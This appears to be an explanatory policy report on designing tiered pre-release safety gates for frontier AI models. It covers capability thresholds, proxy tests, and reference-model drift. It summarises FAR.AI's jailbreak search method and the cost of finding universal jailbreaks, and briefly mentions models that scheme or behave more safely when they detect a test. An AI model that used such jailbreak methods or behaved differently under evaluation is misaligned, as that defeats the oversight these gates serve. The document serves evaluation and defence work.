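# Designing a fast, tiered release gate for frontier AI models

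## What a release gate decides

A release gate is the point at which someone decides whether a new AI model may be released to the public. After the developer finishes the model and before the planned launch date, a person or body with the authority to do so reviews the evidence and clears the model, clears it with conditions, or holds it back. A condition might be a stricter filter on questions about pathogens, or a launch to a small group of customers first.

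Such gates matter most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Developers cannot predict everything a frontier model will be able to do, so they have to run structured tests, called evaluations. The evaluations that matter at a release gate test for dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could help someone do great harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon, or that could let the model itself escape human control. Developers respond to dangerous capabilities with safeguards, which are measures that stop people from using them. They train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and monitor accounts for misuse.

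The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, distinguishes maximal capability evaluations from safeguard evaluations. In a maximal capability evaluation, testers take the model before safeguards are added and push it as far as they can with extra training, careful prompts and added software tools. In a safeguard evaluation, they try to get dangerous material out of the protected model, mostly through prompts. According to the Forum, developers following their own safety frameworks usually check first whether the model crosses a capability threshold, and only if it does must they show that the safeguards bring the remaining risk down to an acceptable level. A model can therefore pass a gate either because it is too weak to do the harm or because it is strong enough but well guarded,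 and each case needs its own evidence.

The methods range from cheap to very expensive. Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks, mostly scored automatically. In red-teaming, people play the attacker. An uplift study measures how much the model adds to what people could do without it. One group works through the steps of a laboratory protocol with the model's help, while a control group has only web search. The uplift is the difference between the two groups' results.

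A checkpoint is a copy of a model that its developer saves during training. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the London evaluator Apollo Research, reports that outside testers have often received only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. A system card is the document a developer publishes alongside a model, with the test results the developer has chosen to report.

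### Who the independent evaluators are

Developers test the same models they sell. Independent evaluators test models from outside the developer, and two of the best known are government bodies.

The UK's AI Security Institute, founded in November 2023, tests whether models could help people hack or misuse chemistry or biology, how far they can act without supervision, how they affect the people who talk to them, and how well their safeguards hold, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Its *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes how its researchers also work with Anthropic and OpenAI to attack safeguards so that the companies can strengthen them. The institute has no legal power to demand a model, so it relies on goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*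 (2026). The arrangement is fragile. In September 2026, Jones reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic had bypassed the institute for the first time. The Trump administration had for a while asked American developers not to share unreleased models with the British, but it had dropped that request by October, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

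The American counterpart, until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It concentrates on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons, according to *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a page from its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that by May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers frequently supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. The center's position has since weakened. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, says it has $10 million a year, about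 an eighth of the British budget, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. NIST does, however, list a new CAISSI draft on how to evaluate uplift, open for public comment until February 2027.

Outside government, four names recur:

- METR measures how long and complicated a task AI agents can finish without human help.
- Apollo Research looks for scheming, which its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) defines as models covertly subverting their developers in pursuit of unintended goals.
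- SecureBio tests whether models give people practical help with dangerous biology.
- FAR.AI attacks safeguards, looking for ways around refusals and filters.

Demand for this work is growing. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), judges that the terms fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had pledged. Huo, in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), notes open questions about evaluators' independence and the state of their science.

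### Clearing a bar and describing a model

People ask these evaluators two different questions, often together. One is whether the model clears the minimum safety bar, the written conditions it must meet for release, and the other is what the model can do and how it behaves. The safety bar question has a yes-or-no answer, but the other is open-ended because there is always another domain to try or another way of asking.

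Testers can establish that a model meets a release condition while knowing very little else about it. Suppose the condition is that a model cannot break into a simulated company network without human help, and the attack takes ten steps. Testers run a weak model forty times, and it gets stuck at step two every time, even with hints and better tools. They have surely made some mistakes, such as using imperfect prompts or perhaps a faulty tool, but those mistakes would have to have held the model back by eight steps to change the answer. The testers can clear the model on this condition after a short, automated test, without knowing how it handles a question about viruses or whether it flatters its users.

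A strong model that usually reaches step nine and stops there is harder to judge, because details that did not matter for the weak model can now change the result. A better prompt, a longer time limit, or a fix to a bug in the simulated network might get it through the last step. The testers have to find out why it stops, whether a patient attacker could push it further, and whether it does better on a different network. By the time they can defend a yes or a no, they have more or less completed the long assessment of the model's abilities in this domain that they hoped to avoid.

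Both models fail the full attack, so a test that counted only completed attacks would give both a score of zero. This is a good reason to follow the AI Security Institute's advice to award partial points or split hard tasks into milestones, which lets testers see how close a model is to a threshold it has not crossed. For outside assessment, the Frontier Model Forum suggests that a targeted check of the developer's own work may be enough when a model is far from critical thresholds, and that assessors also apply their own methods when it is near or past one.

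The saving has limits. A model can be far from the bar in one domain and close to it in another, and the AI Security Institute found that results vary greatly even between different kinds of cyber task, so testers have to establish the distance separately for each condition. Quick automated tests also tend to understate what a model can do. The institute rates their accuracy as low and considers it unsettled how well they can stand in for deeper tests, and how much of a model's full ability any evaluation draws out. A short test therefore supports a pass only when the model is so far from the bar that better elicitation (the effort to draw out the most a model can do) clearly could not close the gap. This reasoning also assumes that the model was trying, which is no longer safe to assume because some models can tell a test from real use and, as Apollo Research (2026) warns, may behave more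 safely in the test.

### Fast but improvised, thorough but late

A good release gate runs quick tests according to a plan written beforehand, and tests more deeply only where the early results warrant it. Designers can get this wrong in two opposite ways.

One approach is to test fast and improvise. An evaluator might get access on a Monday, write some prompts, try a few tools and report a number on Friday. That number depends partly on the evaluator's choices. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) stresses that prompt format, model settings and the software around the model are all part of what a test measures. The Frontier Model Forum reports that assessors who rerun a developer's tests often find subtle problems, including errors in the original setup, scoring methods with hidden biases, and models that react strongly to small changes in wording. Results from different assessors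 are also hard to compare because there are no agreed technical standards.

Improvised tests are almost unusable for a release gate. Nobody can compare their scores with an earlier model's to see whether the danger has grown, or repeat the tests if the developer disputes a hold. The AI Security Institute's staff therefore design and review their experiments, and even approve a draft of the report, before they start work on the model. Only the final prompts and settings are left until afterwards.

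The opposite mistake is to test thoroughly but finish after the launch. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. CAISI's assessment, which NIST lists among the center's news, came later. In cyber tests by the AI Security Institute, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months before it. CAISI may not have had the chance to test it earlier, and a late assessment can still warn network defenders. But it cannot keep the model from the public, because the developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

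Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that short-term tests reveal little about how AI systems perform in the real world, and that governments should build on continuing evaluation. That is a sound case for testing after release as well as before, but it doesn't help the person who must decide before a deadline whether to release a model. Outside evaluators already complain of too little time, and Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that limited access, information and time can make their work less rigorous.

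A test that ends before launch can still come too late for some dangers, because developers use their models internally, often long before the public does. Apollo Research argues that tests on the final checkpoint could not have caught recent incidents, such as the one involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face, because those incidents arose much earlier in development. A release gate only controls release, so risks inside the company need separate checks during training and internal use.

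### The danger of false assurance

The most serious objection to a quick gate is that it may do harm by reassuring people. The public hears that a model passed, but not that the testing took four days and covered three topics. Developers have a strong incentive not to correct that impression. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) observe that evaluations serve as both marketing and governance tools, and that the companies selling AI take a leading part in designing them.

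Gabriel Alfour, co-founder of the campaign group Torchbearer Community, argues in *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* that developers should have to prove that their work is safe. Evaluations, he says, instead let them carry on until an outsider proves that a particular model is dangerous. He adds that, to his knowledge, no outside evaluation has ever blocked, postponed or constrained a model. Torchbearer Community's *Evaluating AI capabilities* argues that even a perfectly trustworthy warning matters only if somebody is required to act on it.

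Readers who replied to Alfour pointed to existing laws, such as the EU AI Act and California's SB 53, and argued that lawmakers find it easier to require testing once competent testers are already at work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri offer some evidence that outside testing makes a difference, crediting the British institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. But finding a vulnerability doesn't necessarily stop a launch, and the replies give no example of outside evaluators stopping one. Who bears the burden of proof largely depends on what happens when the tests are inconclusive. Alfour is right that the developer doesn't bear it if the model is released anyway, but the developer does bear it if the model is held back until the evidence meets the bar.

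To answer the charge of false assurance, whoever runs the gate must state in the verdict what they did not test. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* provides three useful questions: what is someone claiming, what did they test, and does the test support the claim? In the network example, the testers may write that the weak model did not complete this attack, with these tools, in forty attempts, but not that the model is safe or even harmless in cybersecurity. The AI Security Institute likewise says of its own evaluations that the science is too young for them to certify a system as safe.

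Listing the gaps won't fully solve the problem, since a launch announcement can quote the verdict and omit the list. But having no gate is hardly better. Manheim's *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* names two obvious ways to fail, trusting evaluations and ignoring them. A verdict that lists its gaps gives people less excuse for either.

### The order of the work

The first step in building a release gate is to set the conditions a model must meet, because people who write them after seeing the results can fit them to the model they want to ship. The people in charge then decide how much testing a given release needs, and the evaluators get their tests, staff and access ready before the model arrives. Testing begins with a quick screen and moves to slower methods where the screen raises concern. The evaluators also need to work out how many trials it takes to support a pass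 and whether a passing result might be misleading. Someone can reach a verdict only after these steps, and must do so before the deadline. The verdict has little effect unless somebody has the authority to hold the model back.

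## Setting the minimum safety bar

Testers cannot check whether a model is "safe enough" until someone writes down a result that would show it isn't. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* suggests starting from what the developer has already promised. A usage policy might forbid customers to use the model for malicious cyberattacks, but no test of the model could refute a rule for customers. The institute turns the rule into a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from carrying out such attacks. It also advises developers to state which attackers they have in mind and what they are assuming. A release gate also needs a test and the score at which the safeguards fail it. For example, a developer might claim that a person with no hacking experience and $500 to spend cannot get working attack code for more than one in a hundred requests on a given list. Testers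 can find out within days whether that claim is wrong.

Company policies rarely set a measurable safety bar. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria. No company gave a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a success rate below 1% for jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a model's safeguards). Most also described dangerous capabilities in phrases like "meaningful uplift", without specifying how much uplift is meaningful.

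Loose wording also makes companies hard to compare. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) sets their cyber thresholds side by side. Google DeepMind's depends on how much extra harm the model would cause, while OpenAI's depends on what the model can do, so the same model can cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing DeepMind's. Anthropic's February 2026 policy had no cyber threshold.

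Anterola and colleagues propose expected harm as a common unit. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtract the same product for a world without the model. If criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed and each success costs $1 million, the yearly harm without the model is $20 million. A model that raises the success rate to 3% adds $10 million. The added harm also depends on how the developer releases the model, and it can be higher for open weights than for a model on the developer's own servers.

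This is a sensible way to argue about where to set a limit, but testers can't observe expected harm in a week. The inputs are also uncertain. Anterola and colleagues describe their own cyber figures as illustrative, and they found too little evidence to give a number for biology. The bar should therefore be stated as results that a test can produce, and the harm estimate should remain the reason for the limit.

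Four kinds of bar fit this description. A capability limit is a claim that the model cannot do some dangerous thing. A bottleneck test checks whether the model lacks one ability that a given harm requires. A relative bar is a claim that the model is no riskier than one already released. A safeguard floor applies to a model that may well be dangerous, and requires its protections to withstand a defined set of attacks.

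### Capability limits

A capability limit gives the strongest assurance because it doesn't depend on safeguards. If the model cannot carry out an attack, stealing it, removing its refusals or downloading its weights makes little difference. The claim that a model has such a limit is also easy to refute, since one clean success at the attack is enough.

Capability limits go out of date. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reported on 2 December that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network. Once models finish a test, testers can no longer use it to show that they are below the limit or to measure how far past it they have gone.

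In biology, the leading developers have largely stopped relying on this kind of claim. According to the essay *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI all say that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities, and that they have responded with safeguards. Claims of inability can still be useful for higher capability thresholds. According to *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a test of refusals in biology, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.8 could plausibly help people with basic technical training pursue known biological weapons, but did not judge that it crossed the company's threshold for helping experts create new ones. Anthropic therefore needed evidence about safeguards for the lower threshold and evidence of inability for the higher one.

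### When an easier test can stand in for the dangerous task

Testers can't ask a model to make a pathogen or break into a real hospital, so they use proxy tasks, which are safer and usually easier. Proxy validity is whether failing the proxy task rules out success at the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) state in *Declare and Justify* that this requires success at the proxy to be necessary for success at the dangerous task. If a model could do the harm another way, its failure at the proxy proves very little.

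An undefended simulation of a company network can meet this condition fairly well. A real attack on a similar company involves the same steps, plus defenders who may notice. If a model can't get through the undefended version, despite the testers' best efforts to help it, it is unlikely to get through the defended one. A written virology exam is a weaker proxy, because a model could do badly on it and still be good at working out from a photograph why an experiment failed.

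Success at a proxy is also hard to interpret. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* finds that models have quickly reached the top of the public biology benchmarks, including ones designed around practical laboratory skills. A top score means that the benchmark can't be used to show the model is safe, but it doesn't prove that the model is dangerous, because such benchmarks leave out much of the difficulty of real work.

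Proxies don't carry over well between kinds of weapon either. An article in TIME argues that the risk from pandemic viruses is not an adequate proxy for other threats, and that companies focus too much on the lone virus terrorist. A bar therefore needs a separate clause, with its own proxy, for each kind of harm.

Barnett and Thiergart think that evaluators could justify a proxy for human misuse if they understood the possible routes to harm as well as the attackers do. The two see no clear way to justify one for an AI system acting on its own, which might find a route that no human would. They want developers to publish the assumptions behind each evaluation and have outside experts review them. A release gate can include this with little extra work. Under each clause, the developer writes one sentence saying "nobody can do this harm without this ability", and a named specialist signs it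 or explains why not.

### Bottleneck tests

A bottleneck test measures a model on one hard step that an attack needs in order to succeed. Anterola and colleagues model an attack as a chain in which every stage must succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. If a model has a 90% chance at each of four stages and a 1% chance at the fifth, its overall chance is 0.9⁴ × 0.01, or about 0.7%. Testers who measured only the fifth stage would already know that the overall chance cannot exceed 1%. They can skip the other four stages, so this kind of bar takes the least work to test.

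The calculation is different when an attacker can choose between routes. For example, an intruder might enter a network by tricking an employee or by exploiting a software flaw. Suppose a model succeeds 60% of the time at trickery and 1% of the time at exploiting flaws. Its chance of getting in by at least one route is 1 − (0.4 × 0.99), or about 60%. The model would pass a test that covered only software exploitation, even though it gets in more than half the time.

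A human partner can also supply the missing skill. The bottleneck therefore has to be something that both the model and the attackers lack, so the clause must name the attackers. Such skills are becoming less scarce. SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* warns that frontier models are improving at several biological tasks that used to require years of training, which had limited how many people could do harm. Other tools can remove a bottleneck even if the new model doesn't, so specialists should confirm that it still exists before each release.

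### Relative bars and how they drift

A relative bar is easy to apply. Testers run the same tests on the new model and an older one, and many flaws in the tests affect both scores similarly. The older model also has a record of real use.

Companies compare themselves with competitors as well as with their own earlier models. Stelling and colleagues found clauses in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 policies that let them consider rivals' practices. Anthropic reasoned that it might relax its own requirements once a rival had equally dangerous capabilities and weaker protections, because its own model would then add little further risk. That is reasonable for one company, but if every company does it, the standard falls towards that of the least careful developer.

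A relative bar can weaken even within one company. If each release may be up to 10% riskier than the last, the sixth release after the starting model may carry 1.77 times the original risk (1.1 to the sixth power) without any release breaking the rule. A rule of "no riskier than the last model" permits the same drift if the tests are too noisy to detect a 10% difference.

The remedy is to compare every release with the same reference model. With a 10% allowance, each release may then carry at most 1.1 times the reference model's risk, no matter how many releases came before it. The people running the gate have to keep a working copy of the reference model and retest it alongside each new one. They can't reuse its old score, because attack methods and testing software improve, and the new model would face a harder test than the reference did. If they replace the reference, they should publish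 how much extra risk the change permits relative to the original.

A fixed reference stops drift, but the reference model may itself be unsafe. In FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026), low-skill attacks got past DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards 98 to 100% of the time. A public jailbreak written for its predecessor worked unchanged. The new model was no worse than the old one on that weakness, so it would have met a relative bar. A model should therefore have to meet an absolute bar before it serves as the reference.

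Testers also need to compare the models separately in each domain, because an average can hide differences between them. FAR.AI's expert found ten reliable biology jailbreaks for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, the expert found at least as many for Grok 4.5 as for Grok 4.3.

### The FAR.AI safeguard floor

When a developer can't show that a model is too weak to do harm, the case for release depends on its safeguards. These need their own tests, because Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, found only a weak correlation between a model's capability and its resistance to attack. Testers also can't just check that the developer has installed the right protections. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) lists the available types but makes no claim about which combination is best, because measuring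 how well they hold up is still a research problem. It makes more sense to specify the attacks a model must withstand and let the developer decide how to meet that requirement.

The most developed example is FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, published in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, July 2026). It requires reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered attack from a defined family can reliably elicit operational help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. "Reasonable" and "easily discovered" are too loose for a release gate, but the testing behind the leaderboard is much more precise.

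The testers collected 67 known techniques, mostly adapted from public sources. Attackers usually combine several, and these 67 allow more than 100 million valid combinations. The testers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced attacker put together another 500 by hand.

They then wrote 360 attacker goals, which are harmful requests that a safe model should refuse, with 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical requests that are harmful whatever the stated purpose, and outside specialists reviewed these. The other half stated a harmful intention.

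FAR.AI counts a jailbreak as universal when it succeeds on more than three quarters of the requests in a domain. Trying every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the testers narrowed them down in three rounds. They first tried each combination on eight requests per domain and kept those that worked on at least half. They tested the remaining combinations on 24 new requests, kept those that again worked on at least half, and ran these on all 72.

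Three automated graders scored the answers for compliance, relevance and harmful content, and an answer counted as a successful jailbreak only if it passed all three. People labelled 600 answers by hand to check the graders. The graders wrongly flagged 2.3% of the answers that were not jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of those that were.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search | Universal jailbreaks, expert | Average cost of finding one by random search |
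|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found; estimated above about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found; estimated above about $14,000 |

The $58 and $278 are what the testers spent on each model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. The $14,000 (more precisely, $14,200) is a statistical estimate. Timm and colleagues are 95% confident that an attacker with their tools would have to spend at least that much to find a universal jailbreak among these combinations, if one exists.

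The dollar amounts depend heavily on how the attacker searches. In a stricter calculation, the attacker tries each combination briefly and then confirms the promising ones on about a hundred requests. This gives $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. An attacker who skips the brief trial would pay up to $954 for Grok 4.5 and up to about $6,200 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models rank in the same order in every calculation. A gate that measures cost must therefore fix both the dollar amount and the method of calculating it.

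FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reports that $58 was enough for an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain, but the detailed cost estimates record no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models. That absence may reflect grading errors, because the graders missed a third of the real jailbreaks in biology. At that rate, an attack that worked on every biological request would score about 67% on average, below the 75% line. The miss rate must vary between attacks, since the same graders did recognise the ten in Grok 4.3. But a gate that relied on this result should have people reread the results that fell just short of the line.

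Developers have since released newer models. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI testing company Gray Swan, gives the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. In its November 2026 results, this was 1.4% in chemistry and 2.9% in biology for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 5.7% and 6.2% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. These figures can't be compared with FAR.AI's, which measure how hard it is to find an attack that works repeatedly. A low rate per attempt can also mislead, because attackers can retry. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 2.9% chance each time would have about a 77% chance of succeeding at least once in fifty attempts.

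### Why failing tells more than passing

A model that fails FAR.AI's floor almost certainly has weak safeguards. The result would be wrong only if the graders misjudged the answers to most of a domain's 72 requests, and even in chemistry, where their false alarm rate was highest, they wrongly flagged only 7.6% of answers. The failure doesn't show how much harm the model could do, because the testers didn't check whether its answers were accurate.

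Passing is much weaker evidence than failing. The testers left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which they expect to work better against the best-defended models. They also tested models only in chat, without the tools that agents use. An attack that worked on 70% of requests wouldn't count as universal, though it would be enough for most criminals. Davies, of the AI Security Institute, says every system tested has been broken, although the time needed rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months for some models. An organised group could also easily afford $14,000.

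Suppose that only two of ten models could resist a determined attacker. Both pass the floor, but so do four of the eight weak models. Every model that fails is weak, but only two of the six that pass are strong. The gate can therefore safely hold any model that fails, but it has to treat a pass only as permission to go on to the other clauses. FAR.AI takes the same view and said in its announcement that the result for the two best models is not a "certificate of safety".

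### Whether the floor only measures common practice

FAR.AI built its floor from defences that several developers already use, so one could object that it measures common practice rather than safety. If the whole industry were careless, a floor built this way would be low, as would a bar set relative to competitors.

The results answer part of this. Two of the four companies' flagship models failed, so the minimum bar is closer to the best current practice than to the average. Once FAR.AI has fixed the list of attacks, the bar doesn't drop if developers become careless, because models still have to withstand the same attacks.

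The rest of the objection stands. FAR.AI chose attacks that it knew good engineering could stop, and put off more powerful ones because of cost. Its method doesn't tie the floor to how much harm a model could do. A model that gives a novice slight help with a weapon faces the same test as one that could guide the novice through the whole project, although a break in the second model's safeguards would be far worse. Meeting this kind of floor works as a necessary condition, but to decide whether safeguards are sufficient, the gate needs requirements that rise with the model's capabilities.

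*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a 2026 report from the research organisation GovAI, proposes how to build such requirements. Its seven recommendations follow four principles:

- Companies should report safeguard results on shared benchmarks, broken down by type of biological risk, with the share of harmless requests the model wrongly refuses. They should also report in a standard way how easily attackers can bypass the safeguards, and how the model performs when they do.
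- They should report separately on each major way of offering the model, because the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms.
- They should specify how requirements tighten as the model becomes more helpful for biological harm, even within one capability tier, and how they reassess safeguards after new findings.
- They should give vetted researchers access to models with fewer restrictions, and add other oversight to make up for it.

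The paper also sketches "safeguard levels", which would combine several kinds of evidence into a judgement about which attackers a deployment can withstand. It describes the framework as preliminary, and its summary sets no pass marks, so designers of a release gate can adopt the reporting rules now but have to set the pass marks themselves.

Counting wrongly refused requests matters because a model that refuses everything would pass any safeguard floor. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes another index that scores models on refusing harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Harmful and harmless requests are hard to separate in biology. According to *BioTIER*, most existing benchmarks don't distinguish catastrophic risks from legitimate research that could be misused, or from harmless knowledge.

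### A sample bar

In this example, a developer wants to offer a strong model to the public from its own servers, and the gate covers cyberattacks and biological weapons. The numbers are illustrative, and the people running the gate would have to justify their own and set the number of trials before testing begins.

1. With its safeguards removed and the agreed tools available, the model never gets past step six of a ten-step attack on a simulated company network.
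2. People without laboratory training who use the unprotected model solve at most ten percentage points more of a set of laboratory problems than a control group with web search. Two outside biologists have confirmed in writing that novices could not carry out the listed attacks without this skill.
3. If the model fails clause 1 or 2, the gate tests its safeguards in that domain against a fresh sample of known attacks. No attack succeeds on more than half of the harmful requests.
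4. In each domain, attacks succeed against the protected model at most 1.1 times as often as against a named reference model, which has itself met clause 3 and which the testers rerun in the same week.
5. The protected model answers at least 95% of a set of harmless questions from working biologists and security engineers.
6. Clauses 3 to 5 hold separately for every version the public can use. Any version with looser filters is available only to customers whose identity and purpose the developer has checked.

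A result in a test can refute each of the first five clauses, and an inspection of the planned release can refute the sixth. The bar leaves out several questions on purpose, and the verdict should list them:

- Would the model covertly pursue goals of its own? This is the most serious omission. Nobody has a proxy task whose failure would rule it out, so a pass mark would give false comfort.
- Could a skilled attacker break the safeguards by spending weeks adapting to this particular model? The evidence so far suggests that the answer is usually yes.
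- Does the model help with chemical, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons? A good result in biology doesn't settle this, and a fuller bar would need a clause for each.
- Could someone steal the model? That depends on the developer's own computer security, which calls for a different kind of inspection.
- Is the model honest, fair and good for the people who talk to it? Testers can go on studying this after release, when they can also see how people really use it.
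- Are there routes to serious harm that nobody has thought of? Stelling and colleagues found that most companies had made almost no commitment to look for them.

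## Deciding how much testing each release needs

Every release must meet the same bar, but some need far more testing than others to show that they do. A developer that has made its chatbot reply slightly faster shouldn't wait as long as one that has trained a much stronger model. The people running the gate therefore assign each release to a tier, which determines how much testing it receives.

The tier should be set before testing starts so that nobody can fit the decision to the results, which is also why the bar is written first. Evaluators also need to know the tier in order to book specialists and computers.

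Three tiers are enough for a simple gate:

- In the light tier, evaluators run automated tests in every domain the bar covers. They also repeat the safeguard tests wherever the developer has changed the safeguards. This takes a few days.
- In the full tier, they test every clause of the bar, with human specialists where needed. This can take weeks.
- In the extended tier, they do the same work on a model whose safeguards they have tried to remove and whose abilities they have tried to raise with further training.

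A release's tier sets the minimum testing it gets, and a bad result can add more. For example, on 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, after a few days of internal tests, it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the company's highest cyber threshold. By 1 September, 25 days later, it had run more evaluations and concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold. If the gate had allowed only a fixed week for testing, the release decision would have rested on the first warning alone.

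### What can trigger more testing

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the only trigger a developer can measure before the model exists, which is why lawmakers have used it. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and an American executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶ (Toh and Jain, 2026, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*).

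Compute is a crude guide to how much testing a model needs, because developers keep learning to get more out of the same amount. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) notes that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities with less training. A small model trained on a larger one's answers, known as a distilled model, also picks up abilities that its own compute doesn't reflect. Toh and Jain conclude that compute should set a floor, so a large amount can put a model in a higher tier, but a small amount is no reason to put it in a lower one.

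A few general benchmarks are inexpensive to run and measure what a model can actually do. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers behind the leaders, relies heavily on them. A developer can keep using low-cost tests as long as its models score below set thresholds in areas such as question answering, mathematics and programming. But general scores miss narrow skills. A model with extra training on virus data could become much better at virology and no better at mathematics. METR therefore adds separate thresholds for weapons-related science, hacking and AI research, and doesn't let developers rely on the low-cost tests for any model with special training on chemical or biological data. If a model fails any one of these conditions, the developer must start full testing.

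A third trigger is the expected jump over the last model that evaluators tested fully. METR's template measures this jump in effective compute, which counts better training methods as well as more operations. A developer that doubles its compute and also makes training twice as efficient has four times the effective compute, the point at which the template requires a new full evaluation. But nobody can reliably predict what a given increase will do. Anthropic (2026) admits in its log of changes to its safety policy that some of its earlier evaluations were not designed to establish the promised safety margin for a sixfold scale-up. Its methods could not give confident predictions of that kind. A forecast is still useful for reserving evaluators' time, but the measured jump should determine the tier.

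New tools can make a model more dangerous even when its weights stay the same. Toh and Jain grade autonomy from 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources, start other agents or change how it is deployed. A level 3 system works for long periods with authority to act outside the conversation, and they would push anything at that level or above towards the top tier. Customers who build on the model can connect tools that the developer doesn't supply, so an evaluator should classify the model by all the tools that users could attach.

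Capability triggers also miss changes to safeguards. If a developer loosens a biology filter because scientists have complained about refusals, the model's capabilities and benchmark scores stay the same, but it may be far easier to misuse. Instead of running a full assessment, evaluators can repeat the safeguard tests in every domain the changed filter covers.

The last trigger is the form of release. A developer can withdraw a model hosted on its own servers, but not one that people can download. Misuse by outsiders matters less for a model used only inside the company, but that model may have access to the company's code and computers. The release gate doesn't cover internal use, so the developer's own rules have to. OpenAI, for example, requires monitoring for training and evaluations that involve tools if the model is at least as capable as its earlier model Sol (*Pacing model development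 in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026).

### Combining the triggers

Toh and Jain assign a system the highest tier that any of their criteria indicates. Averaging the criteria would let low compute offset a dangerous new tool. Their tiers govern who may use a model, but the rule works equally well for testing. Toh and Jain also don't let a developer's stated purpose lower the tier, so offering a powerful model for education doesn't earn it lighter treatment.

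False alarms can cause a lot of unnecessary testing. Suppose a gate moves an update to a higher tier when any of six triggers goes off, and each trigger goes off wrongly for 10% of harmless updates. If the errors are independent, about 47% of harmless updates (1 − 0.9⁶) will be moved up. Evaluators would soon be overloaded, and developers would press them to ignore the triggers. Escalating one domain at a time can avoid much of this work. For example, a jump in hacking scores would lead to full cyber tests but leave biology in the light tier.

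### How existing schemes decide

By December 2025, nine of the twelve company policies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covered the timing or frequency of evaluations. The three best-known companies use quite different triggers for testing.

OpenAI's scheme comes closest to having a light tier and a full tier. Before release, OpenAI runs every covered model through "scalable evaluations", automated tests for which it sets warning scores in advance. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's own leaders. The group can either decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a "deep dive", which might include expert red-teaming, laboratory studies or outside evaluators. Company leadership makes the final decision.

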